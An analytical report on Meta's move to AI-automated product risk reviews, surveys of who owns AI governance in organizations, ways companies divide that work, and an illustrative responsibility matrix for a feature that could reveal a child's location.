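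Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the project's risks and the requirements for addressing them, and the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

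eMarketer's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a February 2025 report that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. These accounts could both be true, since many changes to a product for teenagers are trivial. However, it is hard to recognize the changes that aren't trivial when the review relies on answers from a team that wants to launch.

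European users may have been partly protected from the change. An internal announcement said that Meta's headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the European Union.

### Objections from former employees

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He saw room for some automation but thought too much would make the reviews worse.

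Meta partly addresses the point about incentives. Its *Privacy progress update* describes privacy as a core component of performance evaluations for engineering teams. That gives engineers a reason to take privacy seriously, but it doesn't cover harms such as a feature that encourages teenagers to starve themselves.

Another former employee called faster reviews "self-defeating", because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems that the company should have taken more seriously. Those problems are also evidence against the old process, since human reviewers had presumably approved many of the products. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more positive. She thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people checked the results.

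The privacy campaign group EPIC raises a different objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, arguing that AI can't make up for flaws in Meta's policies. EPIC points out that Meta changed its chatbots' limits only after news outlets reported that the chatbots were having sexual conversations with minors. An automated reviewer that checks products against company policy will approve a dangerous product if the policy allows it. A human reviewer can question the policy, though the company may not listen.

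### Staff cuts and the 2026 program

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organization, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and "integrity" risks, Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. In a memo to staff, Michel Protti, the executive in charge, said replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results.

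By March 2026, Meta was turning its privacy review into a single Risk Review for privacy, safety and security. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes AI that fills in forms, finds the relevant requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases AI does a first pass, then experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. Manual processes are "the fallback".

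Protti reports "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rates for the old or new reviews. Meta has made such a comparison for content moderation, the separate job of removing posts that break its rules. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content. Some employees say the change has been a mess. A similar figure for product reviews would give critics something to check, though it wouldn't settle every dispute.

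Meta averages 1,800 reviews a month, according to its progress update, which was still online in August 2026. The system contains hundreds of reusable requirements, such as deleting someone's data within a set time after a request. Senior experts handle critical decisions about new products that the requirements may not cover, including some AI features. Meta then turns those decisions into requirements for later projects.

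Reuse works well for a rule about deleting data, but it is riskier when a harm depends on the setting. For example, if the experts allow face recognition for sorting a user's own photos but the resulting requirement doesn't mention that limit, the system might later approve a feature that identifies strangers on the street.

Auditing can reveal weaknesses in such a system but can't catch every bad decision. If Meta automates 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews, the system handles 1,620. Suppose it misses a serious problem in 1% of those, or about 16, and auditors recheck a random 5%, or 81. Even if the auditors recognize every problem they see, they have only a 56% chance of finding at least one of the 16, and on average about 15 would go unnoticed. They would do better to check a larger share of the products that children use.

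Meta's experience with automation is another reason to ask for figures. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the company laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 but dropped plans for another round of cuts in November. Internal data suggested that AI agents weren't delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for. These findings concern the whole company, so they don't show that the risk reviews failed.

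The combined review also covers more kinds of harm than Meta's process for handling privacy incidents after launch. In that process, Meta looks for events that may undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, so the privacy incident team would have no obvious reason to open a case about harmful advice based on accurate data.

### Surveys of ownership

Meta put its combined review under an executive for compliance and privacy. Surveys suggest that privacy staff often lead this work, but the results depend heavily on whom the researchers ask.

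IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. It found that privacy and legal teams were the most common owners of AI governance, and that security teams owned it far less often. The survey dates from spring 2024, so its figures are out of date. Ohio State University's *Privacy experts are most likely to be responsible for RAIM* (responsible AI management) describes an undated survey with a similar result. In it, 60% of respondents said their organization had assigned the work to particular people, who were most likely to have expertise in privacy.

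Security has a larger role in two newer surveys. ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related work, published *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026). The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed organizations in December 2025 and January 2026 for *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The bank MUFG (2026) summarizes the McKinsey survey's results on who owns AI risk.

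| Survey | Who answered | Question | Main answers | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, spring 2024 | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories | Which function has primary responsibility for AI governance? | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17%, data governance 10%, ethics and compliance 6%, security 5% | Probably many companies without privacy staff |
| ISACA, 2026 | More than 3,400 people in audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology | Who has ultimate responsibility for AI? | Board or executives 28%, chief information or technology officer 18%, chief information security officer 13%, don't know 20% | Most designers and product managers |
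| McKinsey, 2025–26 | About 500 organizations, through people who work on AI governance, risk or investment | Which functions have primary responsibility for AI governance? | Mainly technology, information security and compliance | Ordinary product teams, and organizations with nobody in such a role |

None of the three surveys asked the people whom AI systems affect.

Security may have gained influence between 2024 and 2026. In the IAPP survey, 53% of respondents already expected security teams to take on more AI governance work. But the different samples could explain much of the gap, because people are more likely to know about their own department's work. The questions also differ, and a chief information security officer might have ultimate responsibility at a company where a privacy manager runs the program day to day.

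IAPP suggests that privacy teams or ethics and compliance teams are better choices than IT to lead AI governance. In its survey, 67% of respondents with privacy in charge, and 74% with ethics and compliance in charge, felt confident that their organization could comply with the EU's AI Act, compared with 52% overall and 36% where IT was in charge. This is weak evidence for changing who leads, because the survey measured confidence rather than compliance, and the Act's main duties for high-risk systems hadn't started. The 74% also comes from a group of at most about 40 people, whose employers were much larger than average and could probably afford more legal staff.

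McKinsey's survey has a similar problem. Organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI, such as a dedicated governance, audit or ethics team, averaged 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, while those without one averaged 1.8. Richer companies may be more likely both to appoint an owner and to do the other work well. Governance is also one of the five areas McKinsey scores, so appointing an owner probably raises the score by itself.

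Still, uncertainty about ownership can have practical consequences. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident. The growth in dedicated roles may help. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in 2025, and the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%.

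### What different staff think their job is

A Meta employee close to the risk reviews told NPR that the reviewers provide "the human perspective of how things can go wrong". Product staff may see little of that work as their responsibility, which is what Nahar and colleagues found among data scientists.

Troester-Falk writes in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* that many privacy staff have to help lead AI governance before their employer has decided which part of it belongs to privacy. IAPP found that organizations commonly add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments. This saves time, but it can miss harms that involve no personal data.

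Suppose a city uses a model to plan bus routes from passenger counts, and the model cuts the only service to a poor neighborhood because few people ride it. The privacy team finds no personal data, the security team finds no attacker, and the product team sees lower costs. Someone who can't get to work without that bus has been harmed, but none of the three teams normally looks for that kind of harm.

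### Three ways to divide the work

IAPP also describes how several companies organize AI governance. The companies supplied these accounts themselves, so the accounts are more informative about governance structures than about failures.

One arrangement is to have separate teams or committees that pass cases to each other, as Microsoft's security and responsible-AI staff do. Randstad, a recruitment company, has an AI steering committee that makes key decisions and a Data Ethics Advisory Board that looks only at ethical issues, either independently or at the committee's request. Randstad thinks the separation lets each group concentrate on its own mission. The weakness is that a specialist board can't help with a system, such as a hiring tool, unless it hears about it, and the handoff is optional in Microsoft's published planning agents.

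Another arrangement is to put different specialists on one team. Mastercard combined its privacy and data strategy staff into a central AI governance program in 2022. A core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts, data scientists and others screens the company's AI projects, and a council of senior leaders reviews anything potentially high-risk. At TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, the Data & Trust Office works with a "Purple Team" that any employee can join. Its members attack AI systems, suggest defenses, and test whether the systems work properly as well as whether they break.

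Even a combined team won't have every skill. Mastercard's team calls in other staff for subjects such as cybersecurity, so it has to know enough about security to recognize when it needs help. IAPP describes the team and the council as advising other departments on how to reduce risks, so it is unclear whether they can stop a launch.

Under the third arrangement, product teams are responsible for risks, and a central group sets the rules and reviews difficult cases. Meta now works roughly this way. In IBM's version, compliance specialists in the business units help with assessments, a core team runs the program, and an AI Ethics Board governs policies and practices. People who know the product can catch problems early, while it is still easy to change. But Krieger's objection applies, since the people who decide whether a project needs closer review may also have a launch date to meet.

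### One shared risk in a responsibility matrix

Companies can reduce this confusion with a responsibility matrix, a table that lists who decides, who does the work and who gives advice. Mastercard already divides roles in a similar way among a council, a core team and outside experts.

Suppose a social network plans an AI assistant that works out where a user's friends are from their posts and photographs. A man could use it to find a 14-year-old girl he met online. He might steal the account of one of her friends, or persuade her to accept him as a friend and then ask the assistant from his own account. Only stealing the account breaks a security control, but both routes put her in the same danger.

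| Task | Decides | Does the work | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whether the assistant can locate people, and at what age | Council of senior executives | Responsible-AI team | Security, privacy and legal staff; child-safety groups |
| Set the default for sharing locations | Head of responsible AI | Product team | Security and privacy staff; teenagers and parents |
| Protect accounts from theft | Head of security | Security team | Product team |
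| Test whether users can get around the limits | Head of security | AI red team | Responsible-AI team; child-safety groups |
| Turn the assistant off after a serious report | Executive on duty | Product engineers | Security and responsible-AI teams |

Each task has one decision-maker, so nobody can assume that someone else approved it. The product team does much of the work but doesn't decide whether its own feature is safe enough.

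The first decision might never reach the council under a process like the one Meta introduced in 2025. The assistant uses only posts that a user can already see, so the product team could truthfully answer that it exposes no new data. The danger is that the assistant can combine those posts to work out someone's location. Meta's rule that senior experts handle new AI products should catch this, as long as someone recognizes the assistant as a new product rather than a better search box.

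The council can also consult the security team and still approve a feature despite the team's warning that thieves can easily take over teenagers' accounts. The company could require the council to answer such objections in writing, or let the head of security block a launch when a test shows that an attacker can find a child.

The last task needs a plan that covers more than security incidents, because staff may not classify the case as one if the man uses his own account. The engineers could then spend hours asking who has the authority to turn the assistant off. The matrix also leaves out girls who don't have an account but appear in their friends' photographs. Until someone adds a task for them, nobody is responsible for preventing the assistant from revealing where they are.
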